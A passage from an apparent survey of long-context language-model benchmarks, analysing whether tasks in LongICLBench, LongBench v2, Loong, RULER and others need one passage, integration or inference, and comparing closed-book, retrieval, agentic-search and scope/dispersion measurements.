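Li and colleagues argue that LongICLBench is harder than ordinary question answering because the model has to take in the entire input. A short snippet may be enough to answer a question about a long document, but in LongICLBench a model can't know which labels exist, or how they differ, until it has read all the examples. Yu and colleagues nevertheless classify the benchmark only under identification.

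Part of the disagreement is about the difference between reading a text and using it. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the model also has to read the whole text, because the needle could be anywhere, but its answer depends on one sentence. Likewise, a model could read a thousand bank queries, find the two or three most like the new one, and copy their label, which would be identification or close to it. If it instead used all the examples to work out where one label ends and the next begins, it would be integrating most of the context.

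Bertsch and colleagues tested which of these happens by restricting attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier text. Normally, a model can draw on all the earlier examples as it processes each example, so it could in principle work out how the labels differ. The researchers divided the examples into blocks. While processing an example, the model could draw only on that example's block, the two blocks before it and the first block in the prompt. It could still draw on every example when labelling the new case. With blocks of 50 examples from BANKING77, a version of Llama 2 kept 95% of its normal performance. When the block size was fixed at about ten examples or more, adding blocks greatly raised accuracy. The researchers conclude that long prompts help mainly because they give the model more examples to choose from when it labels the new case.

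They also compared random examples with examples chosen by BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. A version of Llama 2 with a 4,000-token window, enough for about 100 BANKING77 examples, reached 93% with examples chosen by BM25. A version with an 80,000-token window reached only 88% with random examples, although it could hold 1,750 of them. BM25 had the advantage of choosing from a training set of about 10,000 examples, but a few similar examples evidently helped more than many random ones.

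Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, respond directly to LongICLBench. For each new case, they removed either the tenth of the examples that least resembled it or the tenth that most resembled it. They repeated this at seven prompt lengths from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens and calculated what they call the sample learning ratio:

ratio = average over the seven lengths of (score without the least similar tenth / score without the most similar tenth).

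Suppose a model scores 80% at every length without the least similar examples and 64% without the most similar ones. The ratio is then 1.25, so the model relied more on the similar examples than on the others. If the score is the same whichever tenth is missing, the ratio is 1.

The ratio was well above 1 for three classification datasets, BANKING77, TREC and CLINC150, and somewhat lower for DialogRE. Removing the most similar examples could also remove the correct label, so the researchers replaced those examples with dissimilar ones that had the same labels, and found the same pattern. When they kept only the most similar tenth of the examples in BANKING77 and CLINC150, two models with about 70 billion parameters did almost as well as with the full set, and at 64,000 tokens the scores converged.

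*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) reports that methods for selecting good examples bring no significant gain over random selection in prompts with many examples. This result would also be expected if models copy from similar examples, because a long random selection is likely to contain some already. In the BANKING77 experiments by Bertsch and colleagues, choosing by BM25 improved accuracy by 51.5 points with one example but only 4.9 points with 1,500.

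The effect of example order is harder to explain by copying alone. When Li and colleagues put all TacRED examples with the same label next to each other, GPT-4-turbo fell from 79.5% to 59.2% and Mistral-7B from 51.6% to 5.1%. Bertsch and colleagues saw a similar drop, of 25.7 points, on a dataset with 151 labels, and infer that a model benefits from seeing examples with different labels close together. Their attention experiment is compatible with this, because with blocks of 50 an example could draw on up to 199 others, more than twice the number of labels in BANKING77. A few hundred examples may therefore be enough for models to learn how neighbouring labels differ.

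On balance, Yu and colleagues are closer to right about BANKING77, where a model needs little more than the closest examples. Their case is weaker for DialogRE, and neither Zou and colleagues nor Bertsch and colleagues ran these tests on TacRED, Few-NERD or Discovery. Calling BANKING77 an identification task also stretches the term somewhat, because no sentence in the context states what the new customer wants. The model has to find a similar query and reuse its label.

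DialogRE and TacRED also involve some inference, but from the new case rather than from the long list of examples. In one DialogRE sample, a character says that "27 is a dangerous eye age", and the correct label for the relation between the speaker and the number is age. A reader has to infer that the speaker is 27, but can do so from only a few lines of dialogue.

Researchers can also use many examples to test tasks other than classification, such as writing summaries and solving mathematics problems. Zou and colleagues found ratios close to 1 for these two kinds of task and concluded that they require a model to learn from all the examples. However, a model that ignored the examples would also produce a ratio near 1. On some of these tasks, the researchers found that new examples helped little more than repeats of the old ones.

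### How the LongBench v2 questions came about

Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *LongBench v2*, set out to fix what they saw as a weakness of existing benchmarks, including the first LongBench. Many of the questions could be answered by finding a passage, and scoring by F1 and ROUGE was unreliable. The new benchmark has 503 multiple-choice questions in English, with four options each. The contexts range from about 8,000 to 2 million words, with a median of 54,000. Each question went through several steps:

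1. **Writing.** One of 97 writers, all with a university degree or studying for one, uploaded documents that they had read or used themselves. The writer then composed a question, four options, the correct answer and a note of the evidence. The guidelines ruled out counting large numbers of things, finding a single fact, specialist knowledge and deliberately awkward questions.
2. **Automated check.** Three models (GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4-Air and GLM-4-Flash) tried the question. If all three answered correctly, the writer had to make it harder.
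3. **Human check.** One of 24 expert reviewers tried to answer with the help of search tools. The question went back to the writer if the reviewer answered correctly within three minutes, found the question unsuitable or disagreed with the reference answer.
4. **Revision.** The writer could revise a rejected question up to five times before the team dropped it.

Writers earned 100 yuan for each accepted question, plus up to 50 for a long document and another 50 for a difficult question. The whole collection cost about 100,000 yuan. The researchers checked a sample of 70 questions. They judged 68 completely correct, and could not find the answers to 67 within 15 minutes of searching online.

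This careful process selects questions for difficulty, not for a particular competency. A reviewer can take more than three minutes to find a fact that is in an unexpected place or worded differently from the question, even if the answer requires no inference. The automated check has a similar limitation, because three small models can fail on a question for many reasons.

The checks also lowered the scores. GPT-4o-mini scored 29.3% on the finished benchmark, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers had used its correct answers to help decide which questions to reject. The human score is also lower because questions were revised when reviewers answered them correctly and quickly.

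### The first results on LongBench v2

The human experts answered 53.7% of the questions correctly. After 15 minutes they could say that they didn't know, which they did for 8% of the questions. The score therefore reflects what an educated person can find out in about that time, and someone with a whole day to read the documents would presumably do much better. The best model that answered directly, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, scored 50.1%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, scored 57.7%.

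With 503 questions, each of these scores has a standard error of about two percentage points, so o1-preview's four-point lead over the experts could be due to chance. All of these models are now obsolete.

Bai and colleagues also divide the questions into 192 easy and 311 hard ones. A question counts as hard only if the reviewer could not solve it within ten minutes and at least two of the three checking models got it wrong. This definition largely explains why humans scored 100% on the easy questions and 25.1% on the hard ones. GPT-4o's scores of 57.4% and 45.6% are more informative because it wasn't one of the checking models.

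Scores for different lengths are also hard to compare. o1-preview scored 62.6% on contexts below 32,000 words, 53.5% on those up to 128,000 and 58.1% on longer ones. The tasks differ between these length groups, so the researchers recommend comparing different models within a group rather than one model across groups.

### Which LongBench v2 questions require inference

The 503 questions fall into six categories with 20 subtasks. The examples in the table come from the task descriptions.

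| Category | Questions | Median length in words | Human score | Example | What the answer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single document | 175 | 51,000 | 55% | Who committed the murder in a detective novel | Inference in detective novels, otherwise varies |
| Several documents | 125 | 34,000 | 36% | How the method in one paper improves on that in another | Integration, sometimes inference |
| Learning from a long context | 81 | 71,000 | 63% | How to translate a sentence from Kalamang, a rare language | Inference, except in many user-guide questions |
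| Long dialogues | 39 | 25,000 | 79% | How long a user has lived in their current apartment | Identification or integration |
| Code repositories | 50 | 167,000 | 44% | How to change a program so that it supports a certain data format | Integration, often inference |
| Tables and knowledge graphs | 33 | 49,000 | 73% | Which entertainment industry grew most from 2021 to 2023 | Integration |

The 22 questions about detective novels are the clearest case of inference. Under the instructions, a reader must be able to work out the answer from most of the novel, but the text must not give the answer or the full reasoning. Another 20 questions require translating to or from Kalamang or Zhuang using a vocabulary book, so the model has to combine entries into a sentence that the book doesn't contain.

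Another 21 questions, like those in LongICLBench, require the model to classify something from many examples, but anonymous labels replace the original names. In BANKING77, a label such as "lost or stolen card" reveals its meaning, so a model might match a query to it without learning much from the examples. With anonymous labels, the model has to work out from the examples what each label means. This is inference in the broad sense, although a model could again take a shortcut by copying the label from a similar example.

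These three subtasks contain 63 questions, or about 13% of the benchmark. The rules for the other subtasks don't guarantee that inference is necessary. Every question about several documents must draw on at least two of them, so these are integration questions by design. All the documents must be relevant, so there are no whole distractor documents like those that fill HotpotQA's contexts. Some of these questions clearly go beyond integration, such as one about how the law should classify a defendant's crime. Others may only require comparing figures from different years.

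The 20 questions about the order of events in a novel mainly require a reader to find four events and compare their positions. The 15 questions about knowledge graphs resemble the chained questions in MuSiQue. They involve chains of links between items, and codes replace the items' names so that a model can't answer from memory.

The descriptions of several subtasks even include example questions that look like identification: which methods the researchers in a study used to collect data, who qualifies for a grant, and how to take time-lapse photographs with a certain device. These examples only illustrate the subtasks, and the checks may have removed such simple questions from the final set. But the guidelines permit "complex information extraction" alongside reasoning and integration. The inference label from Yu and colleagues is therefore correct for part of LongBench v2, but the overall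 score does not measure inference alone.

Human accuracy does not consistently fall as questions require more inference, either. The experts answered 64% of the detective questions and 75% of the translation questions correctly, but only 22% of the questions comparing academic papers or textbooks. A low score in a category can result from dense or unfamiliar material as easily as from difficult inferences.

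Extra reasoning helped the models. Asking the open models to think step by step raised their scores by an average of 3.4 points, and o1-preview scored 7.6 points higher than GPT-4o. Its advantage was clearest on questions about several documents, learning from a long context and code. Bai and colleagues see this as evidence that the benchmark places greater demands on reasoning. That is plausible, but writing out its thoughts can also help a model collect facts from different places before it answers, so the gains could come from better integration as well as better inference.

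## Why many questions need only one passage, and how this is tested

A reader can often answer a question about a long text from a single paragraph, and sometimes without seeing the text at all. Such questions are common because several ordinary ways of making a benchmark produce them. Task descriptions don't show how often this happens, so researchers remove some or all of the text and check whether the model's score falls.

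### How benchmarks come to contain such questions

The easiest way to make a long-context benchmark is to lengthen a short one. BABILong, for example, takes very short stories from bAbI, a 2015 collection, about things like who went to which room, and scatters their sentences through the text of books. Belcak and colleagues ran it with up to a million tokens. However long the text gets, the evidence is still a few sentences that look nothing like the book around them. In *GSM-∞*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) call such padding "detectable noise" because a search program can easily tell it from the evidence. In *Leave No Document Behind*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) also criticise benchmarks that only add distractors to existing short questions. LongBench's version of HotpotQA is also a lengthened short benchmark, although its distractors are at least Wikipedia passages like the evidence.

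Many questions also need only one passage because people or models often write each question from a single passage, which is a convenient way to ensure it has an answer. In RGB, ChatGPT wrote each single-fact question from one news article, so that article is enough to answer the question, whatever other documents come with it.

Automatic scoring also encourages short answers that a model can copy from the text. SQuAD's crowd workers wrote questions about a paragraph and had to mark each answer as a run of words in it, which made exact match and F1 easy to apply. This format limits each answer to words from one place in the text. An answer about a character's motives may draw on half a novel and allow many wordings. Bai and colleagues avoided this problem in LongBench v2 by using multiple choice, while Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the answers in Loong from 0 to 100 for accuracy, completeness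 and freedom from invented statements.

Planted facts are popular because they can be inserted into text of any length. Goldman and colleagues point out that benchmarks built on natural texts are hard to lengthen as context windows grow, and that few coherent texts are long enough to fill the newer windows. By contrast, the needle test that Belcak and colleagues used has 125 cases of 16,000 to about 500,000 tokens, which differ only in the length of the surrounding essays and the position of the planted sentence.

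Finally, questions that depend on a whole book take a lot of time and money to write and check. LongBench v2 cost about 200 yuan per question and took more than two months to produce. For *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025), annotators judged whether an invented backstory for a character is consistent with the novel. One backstory explains how Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, became an expert in toxicology. It conflicts with the novel partly because he never shows such expertise, and no single passage can establish that. The annotators had already read the books several times, and they still needed about ten minutes for each of the 795 cases, or some 130 hours in total.

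To reduce the work of writing questions about the financial reports in Loong, Wang and colleagues chose several hundred key attributes, had GPT-4o extract their values from the reports, and based the questions on these values instead of the full text. This is sensible, but it favours questions about values that a reader can look up one at a time.

### Asking the questions without the text

In a closed-book test, the model receives the question and any answer options, but not the text. A high score means that the model can answer without the text, because it knows the answers from training or can rule out the wrong options. On LongBench v2, GPT-4o scored 33.1% without the text and 50.1% with it. The other four models that Bai and colleagues tested this way scored between 25.8% and 30.0% without the text, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

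A correction for guessing makes these scores easier to interpret. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, then

expected score = *k* + 0.25 × (1 − *k*), so *k* = (score − 0.25) / 0.75.

For GPT-4o, *k* is about 11%. It rises to 20% for questions about single documents, on which the model scored 40.0% without the text. Bai and colleagues suspect that some of the novels and other documents were in the training data. On tables and knowledge graphs, GPT-4o scored 18.2% without the text, so there is no sign that it knew any of the answers. The formula is rough because it treats partial knowledge, such as being able to exclude two options, as a mixture of knowing and guessing.

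Some other reading tests depend much less on their texts. Yu, Chung and colleagues gave GPT-4o about 100 questions from each of three story benchmarks, along with the public part of a fourth (NoCha) and their own benchmark, PRELUDE. The model answered with no text, one passage, and twenty passages.

| Benchmark | Guessing | No text | One passage | Twenty passages | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
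| InfiniteBench, multiple choice | 25.0% | 77.0% | 84.0% | 85.0% | Near 100% |
| DetectiveQA | 25.0% | 50.5% | 55.2% | 73.3% | 94.0% |
| NarrativeQA | 7.1% | 36.1% | 32.9% | 35.9% | 64.3% |
| NoCha, public part | 50.0% | 80.2% | 57.4% | 73.8% | 97.0% |
| PRELUDE | 50.0% | 56.0% | 53.0% | 59.0% | 82.0% |

After the same correction, GPT-4o could answer about 69% of the InfiniteBench questions without the text. NoCha used recently published novels to try to prevent this, but newer models learn about those books too. Closed-book results therefore go out of date, and the low closed-book scores on LongBench v2 from 2024 are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

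A model can't have learned the answers to new questions about old books, but it may remember the books. On PRELUDE, which pairs new backstories with existing novels, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 68.7% of a subset of 100 cases correctly without being given the books. The researchers checked its explanations in the most accurate of three runs and found that it was right for valid reasons in only 43% of cases. With only two possible answers, a model can often be right by luck or for a bad reason.

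A low closed-book score shows only that the model needs something from the text, which could be a single sentence. For example, a model can't guess a random passphrase hidden in a book, so its closed-book score on a passphrase test is about zero, even though the test requires only identification.

### Giving the model part of the text

Partial-input tests are older than today's long-context models. For *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (2018), Divyansh Kaushik and Zachary Lipton trained models on only the questions or only the passages of five popular benchmarks. On 14 of the 20 bAbI tasks, models that never saw the question answered more than half of the items correctly. The Children's Book Test supplies twenty sentences of a story and asks for a word missing from the next, but models reached comparable accuracy with only the last of the twenty. Partial inputs were less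 effective on SQuAD. These models were trained on each benchmark, so they could exploit statistical patterns that an ordinary reader would not notice. The results therefore show that a benchmark has shortcuts, but not that every model uses them.

A year later, Sewon Min and colleagues applied a similar idea to HotpotQA in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*. Each HotpotQA question comes with ten paragraphs, and the answer is supposed to require two of them. Their model read each paragraph separately, proposed an answer from each, and returned the one from the most promising paragraph. It could not combine paragraphs, but it reached an F1 of 67%, comparable to the scores of the best models designed to do so. People could also answer more than 80% of the questions when some of the necessary paragraphs were missing.

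In the footbridge file, "When did the 62-metre footbridge open?" is meant to require both 4a and 2a. But 2a contains the only opening date in the file, so someone who has read only the newspaper report can answer correctly without knowing the bridge's length. Both steps would be necessary if the file also gave an opening date for the Mill Lane footbridge. Min and colleagues found that HotpotQA questions often had this weakness, because they asked for a specific type of thing and there were few candidates of that type. In other cases, one paragraph happened to contain the facts that were meant to come from two.

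Harsh Trivedi and colleagues designed MuSiQue, published in 2022, to prevent these shortcuts. They joined single-step questions into chains, so that the answer to one step was part of the next question. They dropped combinations in which a model could answer a later step without the earlier answer, and added distractor paragraphs that resembled the evidence. The dataset has about 25,000 questions. A model limited to single steps scored about 30 F1 points lower on MuSiQue than on earlier datasets of this kind. The difference in construction may partly explain why GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k did so much worse on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA in LongBench.

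Yu, Chung and colleagues extended the partial-input test to book-length texts, using the one-passage and twenty-passage conditions in the table above. A search program found the twenty passages most similar to the question and its correct answer, and GPT-4o then picked the best one. An ordinary retrieval pipeline doesn't have the correct answer to search with, so these scores are better read as an estimate of how much the passages help than as a test of search.

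On InfiniteBench, one passage raised the score by seven points over the closed-book result, and the other nineteen added only one more. With about 100 questions, a one-point difference could easily be chance. On DetectiveQA, one passage added about five points and all twenty added 23, so many of its questions evidently depend on clues from several places. The NoCha and NarrativeQA results are hard to use for this comparison because the passages did not raise GPT-4o's score above its closed-book result.

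### Replacing the text with search results

A more practical test replaces the long text with the passages an ordinary retrieval pipeline selects from it. If the score doesn't fall, the model evidently did not need the rest of the text.

Bai and colleagues tested retrieval on LongBench v2. They cut each text into 512-token chunks, ranked these by their similarity to the question and answer options, and gave the models the top 4 to 256 chunks in their original order. With 64 chunks, or about 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-72B scored 4.1 points higher than with a full context of up to 128,000 tokens, and GLM-4-Plus also improved. GPT-4o's best retrieval score, with 256 chunks, was 0.6 points below its full-context score, a difference of about three questions.

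LongBench v2 concludes that retrieval alone cannot solve its benchmark. Its experiment gives only limited support for this, since two of the three models did better with retrieval. The experiment is not strong evidence that retrieval is enough either, because the median text has about 72,000 tokens and 64 retrieved chunks cover nearly half of it.

Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025), in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, gave GPT-4o 30,000 retrieved tokens from InfiniteBench texts averaging 184,000, and it answered 93.1% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The closed-book score, with no text provided, was 77%, so reading explains only a modest part of this result, which is limited evidence that a sixth of the text is enough. When the chunks were in order of similarity instead of their original order, the score fell to 87.8%,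 so the model seems to have used connections between passages as well as individual passages. On QuALITY, whose texts have only 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, providing the full text gave a score of 91.2% and beat every retrieval method, which suggests that selecting passages has little benefit when the whole text is short enough to read easily.

Zhou and colleagues allowed far less text, 2,048 retrieved tokens at a time. They compared Llama-3.1-70B given the full context with two retrieval pipelines using the same model. The first searched once, using the question. The second let the model write new search queries for up to ten rounds, with only the latest results and its own earlier output in context. The table gives some of their results on LongBench (the longest group of texts only), LongBench v2 and RULER, a set of artificial tasks.

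| Task | Full text | One search | Repeated searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, following a chain of variables, 64,000 tokens | 100% | 78.4% | 98.8% |
| RULER, finding the most common words, 32,000 tokens | 95.2% | 5.2% | 7.6% |
| LongBench, TriviaQA | 94.0% | 91.0% | 91.5% |
| LongBench, HotpotQA | 76.4% | 63.1% | 55.9% |
| LongBench, 2WikiMultihopQA | 59.6% | 48.4% | 38.8% |
| LongBench, PassageCount | 32.0% | 0.0% | 6.0% |
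| LongBench v2 | 30% | 25% | 33% |

Zhou and colleagues describe retrieval as generally on par with the full text, and conclude that these benchmarks are too simple or contain noise that is too easy to detect. Their results for TriviaQA and most needle tasks support this, but both pipelines lost at least eleven points on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. Retrieval also failed on the two tasks that require counting across the whole text.

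The LongBench v2 scores can't show whether the questions need more than one passage. All three are close to the 25% expected from guessing, and methods that do little better than chance will look equal whatever the questions require. The sample also appears to be only 100 questions, judging by the percentages for easy and hard questions, which gives each score a standard error of four to five points.

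In LOFT, the fourth benchmark in the comparison, the model must name the relevant documents in a collection of about 128,000 tokens. The single search matched or beat the full text on 11 of 12 datasets, which is unsurprising because the task is itself a search.

### When search fails

A failed search doesn't prove that a question needs a lot of text, because the evidence may be short but hard to find. For GSM-∞, for example, Zhou and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems about quantities such as the number of eagles on a ranch. It adds distractors by calculating unnecessary quantities from the necessary ones. A distractor about the eagles on Hamilton Farm may therefore refer to those on Bundle Ranch and look just as relevant as the evidence. The search program could not separate evidence from distractors, and Llama-3.1-70B did much better with the full text than with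 either pipeline, even at 8,000 tokens. But a problem may take only five arithmetic steps, so a reader who knew which sentences to choose would need only a handful.

The same caution applies to Loong, whose questions draw on an average of 11 financial reports, legal cases or academic papers. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Qwen2-72B between 5 and 50 retrieved chunks of 1,024 tokens each. Retrieval lowered overall scores but helped somewhat with questions about a single document and with texts too long for the models' context windows. The researchers see this as evidence that Loong tests comprehensive understanding of long texts.

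A simpler explanation for at least some of the decline is that a single search may not find every passage a question needs. To find which of eleven companies had the highest revenue, a model needs one figure from each company's report, but a single search may return several passages from one report and none from another. A person could search the reports one by one and write down each figure, without reading any report from beginning to end.

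### Letting the model search for itself

Belcak and colleagues tested this kind of reading by storing texts as files and giving the model a command line, where it could search for words and read short sections. The reading tool returned about 6,000 characters by default and never more than 8,000. They instructed the model to read only what it needed. If the conversation reached a limit, usually 12,000 tokens, the model had to summarize its progress and continue in a fresh context with only the task and the summary. In most runs, the context could not exceed 16,000 tokens.

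One LongBench v2 question asks the model to translate a Kalamang sentence using a grammar about a million characters long. The model searched for a word from the sentence, opened the 36 lines around a match, and then looked up related grammar and examples. Unlike with the one-time search in earlier experiments, the model can use each result to decide what to look for next.

The table compares the scores with those of a baseline that, according to the researchers, received the full text. The scores for Loong are average ratings, and those for RULER are the share of required answers found. In Counting-Stars, the model has to recover 32 numbers from a text, and the score is the share of perfect answers. AA-LCR has 100 questions about sets of real documents.

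| Benchmark | Opus 4.5, baseline | Opus 4.5, files | GPT 5.6 Sol, baseline | GPT 5.6 Sol, files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | 68.0% | 67.6% | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| Loong | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| AA-LCR | 65.0% | 84.0% | 82.0% | 83.0% |
| Needle test | 60.0% | 100% | 80.0% | 100% |
| RULER | 62.5% | 95.7% | 65.5% | 96.4% |
| Counting-Stars | 65.1% | 81.2% | 76.6% | 81.2% |
| BABILong | 67.1% | 92.0% | 70.7% | 94.0% |

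The Loong result is the most informative because it reverses the earlier finding that retrieval lowers scores on this benchmark. The new models are much stronger, but they also did better with files than with the full text. The full-text runs used about 170,000 tokens per question, while the runs with files used about 35,000 new tokens for Opus 4.5 and 19,000 for GPT 5.6 Sol, including the instructions. Most Loong questions require facts from several documents, but evidently don't require reading most of the text in them.

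The size of the gains is harder to interpret. On Loong, the models wrote more than 4,000 tokens per question when they worked with files, but about 200 or fewer when they were given the full text. Some of the improvement may therefore come from working step by step, as it did when Bai and colleagues asked models to reason before answering. A fairer baseline would give the models the full text and let them write as much as they did with files.

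Belcak and colleagues ran RULER at 256,000 and 500,000 tokens, but Opus 4.5 has a context window of only 200,000, so its baseline can't have seen the whole text at once. Another problem is that a model with a command line can count words with a program instead of reading them, which could help on the RULER tasks where ordinary retrieval fails.

On LongBench v2, the baseline seems to have read only part of the texts. They average 104,000 words, or roughly 138,000 tokens, but the baseline runs took in only about 35,000 new tokens per question for Opus 4.5 and 18,000 for GPT 5.6 Sol. The runs also reused large amounts of earlier conversation, which is typical of a model that works in many steps. The comparison is therefore probably between selective reading with summaries and selective reading without them. Both models still scored about 70% after taking in, on average, less than a third of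 the text. It is not known how much better they would have done with the full text.

Belcak and colleagues also found that the conversations did not grow in proportion to the documents, which suggests that longer texts do not usually contain proportionally more evidence. They report finding no inherently long-context tasks, but acknowledge that their experiments do not rule out tasks that benefit from a long context.

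### What a question may still require

A question that can be answered from a few passages may still need integration or inference. Suppose the footbridge file were hidden among a million tokens of other council papers. A search for footbridges and wind speeds could find sentences 3a, 4a and 4b, which together have fewer than a hundred words, but the model would still have to infer from them which bridge had to close. A retrieval test would show that the question needs little text, but not that it tests only identification.

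Yu, Chung and colleagues offer some evidence that this distinction matters. They gave the same kind of twenty-passage selection to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and QwQ-32B, a larger one trained to reason. On DetectiveQA, the small model scored 68.6% and the larger one 81.0%. On NarrativeQA, they scored 24.0% and 42.3%. Search can't explain these gaps, because the passages had already been selected. Better reasoning probably explains part of them, though the larger model may also have retained more about the books from training.

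Retrieval is also a useful skill. Goldman and colleagues consider questions with little, easily found evidence the least informative about long-context ability, but they acknowledge that such tasks are relevant to many common uses. For example, a lawyer may need a model that can reliably find one clause in a thousand pages of contracts. A needle-like test with realistic distractors is a good way to compare models for this, though it would be a poor guide to whether they can tell if any two of the contracts conflict.

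## Measuring how much text and how many steps a question needs

Competency labels identify the kind of question but not how much text or how many steps it needs. Two integration questions get the same label even if one needs two neighbouring sentences and the other needs forty figures from across a book. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to measure these differences for each question.

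### Scope and dispersion

Much of the vocabulary comes from Goldman and colleagues, who define the scope of a task as the smallest amount of information needed to complete it, and its dispersion as the difficulty of finding that information. Dispersion rises when the wording or surrounding context obscures the information, when irrelevant text separates the necessary pieces, and when the text seldom repeats them.

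The opening section's question about New York City's population has small scope and low dispersion, while its question about the mayor and Hurricane Sandy has higher dispersion. Asking how many syllables the article contains has very large scope, because every word counts, but low dispersion, because syllables are easy to spot. Asking what makes the city prominent on the world stage has large scope and high dispersion, because the reasons are scattered through the article and a reader has to judge which facts count as reasons.

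Goldman and colleagues also sorted existing benchmarks into four groups. LongBench has datasets in all four, which is another reason to be wary of its average score.

| | Small scope | Large scope |
|---|---|---|
| Low dispersion | Qasper, NarrativeQA, MultiFieldQA | PassageCount, PassageRetrieval, QMSum |
| High dispersion | HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue, DuReader, LCC, RepoBench-P | GovReport, MultiNews, VCSUM |

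Nearly all the tasks in the bottom right group are summaries, and the book summaries cover texts of at most about 20,000 tokens. The researchers conclude that tasks with both large scope and high dispersion are rare, although they would best test long-context ability.

They acknowledge that the placement is subjective, and it isn't entirely consistent. In the text, they give finding the most common words, a RULER task, as an example of very large scope and low dispersion, but the detailed table lists RULER's aggregation tasks under small scope and high dispersion.

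Jalocha and Michelsen (2026) later used scope and dispersion to classify their own benchmark, *CRAwLeR*. It tests search in Danish and Polish laws, where a passage may make sense only after the reader follows a reference such as "paragraph 4(1)" to another passage. They argue that the scope is low because most queries target one short passage, and that the dispersion is high because the relevant passages are a small part of the document, depend on each other for their meaning and have no duplicates elsewhere. This is reasonable, but it treats the small share of relevant text as a sign of both low scope and high dispersion, which are hard to keep apart without formulas.

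### Asking a model which chunks matter

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *ETHIC*, turned something close to scope into a number, which they call information coverage. They split a text into T chunks of up to 512 tokens and show GPT-4o one chunk at a time, together with the question. GPT-4o gives the chunk a 1 if a reader needs to take it into account and a 0 if not. Then

coverage = (sum of the T judgements) / T.

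By this measure, questions in LooGLE need 9.6% of their text on average, those in Loong 14.4% and those in InfiniteBench 16.5%. ZeroSCROLLS had the highest figure of the earlier benchmarks, at 56.1%. Lee and colleagues then designed 1,986 tasks that need 91.0% of their text on average. For example, a model has to list every character in a book, summarise every section of a debate, or put shuffled summaries back into the order of the text.

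GPT-4o mini did consistently better on ordinary questions about the same texts than on the high-coverage tasks. Lee and colleagues see this as evidence that coverage is a key factor in performance. But these tasks usually also require much longer answers. When GPT-4o listed names and numbers, about 91% of the short word sequences in its output were repeats, so some of the low scores probably reflect trouble with writing long lists. The researchers acknowledge that they did not separate reading difficulties from writing difficulties.

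Judging chunks one at a time can miss evidence. In the footbridge file, sentence 4a gives only the lengths of the two bridges. A judge who sees that sentence without the safety rule can't know that a bridge's length affects whether it had to close. The measure is therefore least reliable for questions that require linking several facts.

### Finding the shortest passage that is enough

Yang (2024), in *Retrieval Or Holistic Understanding?*, gives a model many short excerpts from the text and records how often it can answer the question, rather than asking a judge what the question needs. If the model can answer only from a long excerpt, the question presumably needs a long stretch of text.

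Suppose that a text has L sentences and that the evidence is one unbroken passage of λ sentences, which occurs only once. A random excerpt of C sentences, with C at least as large as λ, contains the whole passage with probability

(C − λ + 1) / (L − λ + 1).

If a text has 100 sentences and the evidence is a passage of five, an excerpt of 20 sentences has a 16/96 chance, or about 17%, of containing the whole passage. The chance is higher if the text repeats the evidence. Yang can estimate the length of the passage and the number of copies by comparing success rates for excerpts of different lengths. The calculation also allows for lucky guesses and answers that the model remembers from training.

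Yang applied this to 44 tasks from three benchmark collections, including LongBench. The estimates differ greatly even within a single task. In QuALITY, a question about why a character is described as unconscious during his language lessons needs one unit of text, usually a sentence. A question about why one character would frame another for theft needs about 50 units, and a question about the number of sentences in the story needs the whole text.

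The method can evidently give the same result for a question the text doesn't answer as for one that needs the whole text. For example, it estimated that the whole text was needed to tell whether a property firm has a larger market share in leasing than in capital markets, although the text gives neither share. The estimates also depend on the model that reads the excerpts. Yang compared two models and found only moderate rank correlations, with medians of 0.43 for passage length and 0.41 for the number of copies.

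### Formulas for scope, dispersion and depth

Qin and colleagues define scope and dispersion by the positions of the evidence. Let L be the length of the text in tokens, S the number of tokens that are evidence, and H the distance from the first evidence token to the last, counting both. Then

scope = S / L

dispersion = (H − S) / (L − S).

Dispersion is the share of the irrelevant text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. It is 0 if the evidence is a single block and 1 if the evidence reaches from the first token of the text to the last.

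Suppose a text of 100,000 tokens has evidence at tokens 10,000–10,199, 40,000–40,099 and 70,000–70,199. The three pieces contain 200, 100 and 200 tokens, so S is 500 and the scope is 0.5%. H is 70,199 − 10,000 + 1 = 60,200. The dispersion is (60,200 − 500) / (100,000 − 500) = 59,700 / 99,500 = 0.60.

The other two methods would give quite different results for the same text. If Lee and colleagues cut it into 512-token chunks, four of the 196 chunks would contain evidence, a coverage of 2%, or four times the scope. Yang's measure would combine the effects of scope and dispersion, because the shortest excerpt containing all the evidence would be 60,200 tokens long.

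The dispersion formula depends almost entirely on the first and last pieces of evidence. Without the middle piece, the dispersion would still be 0.60. Dispersion also depends on where the irrelevant text is. Adding 100,000 irrelevant tokens to the end of the text would lower it to 0.30, although the pieces of evidence would be as far apart as before. Scope and dispersion therefore need to be interpreted together with length.

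Reasoning depth is the number of steps on the longest chain from the evidence to the answer, where each step depends on the one before. Looking up a fact in the text has a depth of 1. Any step that uses earlier results has a depth one greater than the deepest of them. In the earlier question about which of two films came out first, both lookups have a depth of 1 and the comparison has a depth of 2. Comparing ten films would take more lookups, but the depth would still be 2.

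### How the questions in LURCH were measured

Qin and colleagues built LURCH by filtering 323,040 questions from 26 sources down to 6,550 from 17. They chose English questions about natural texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, and excluded tasks that mainly require finding a single fact and questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer without the text. DocFinQA (financial reports), HotpotQA, and SciTrek, which requires counting, sorting and comparing across scientific articles, supply 71% of the final set. LongBench v2 supplies 141 questions and Loong supplies 376.

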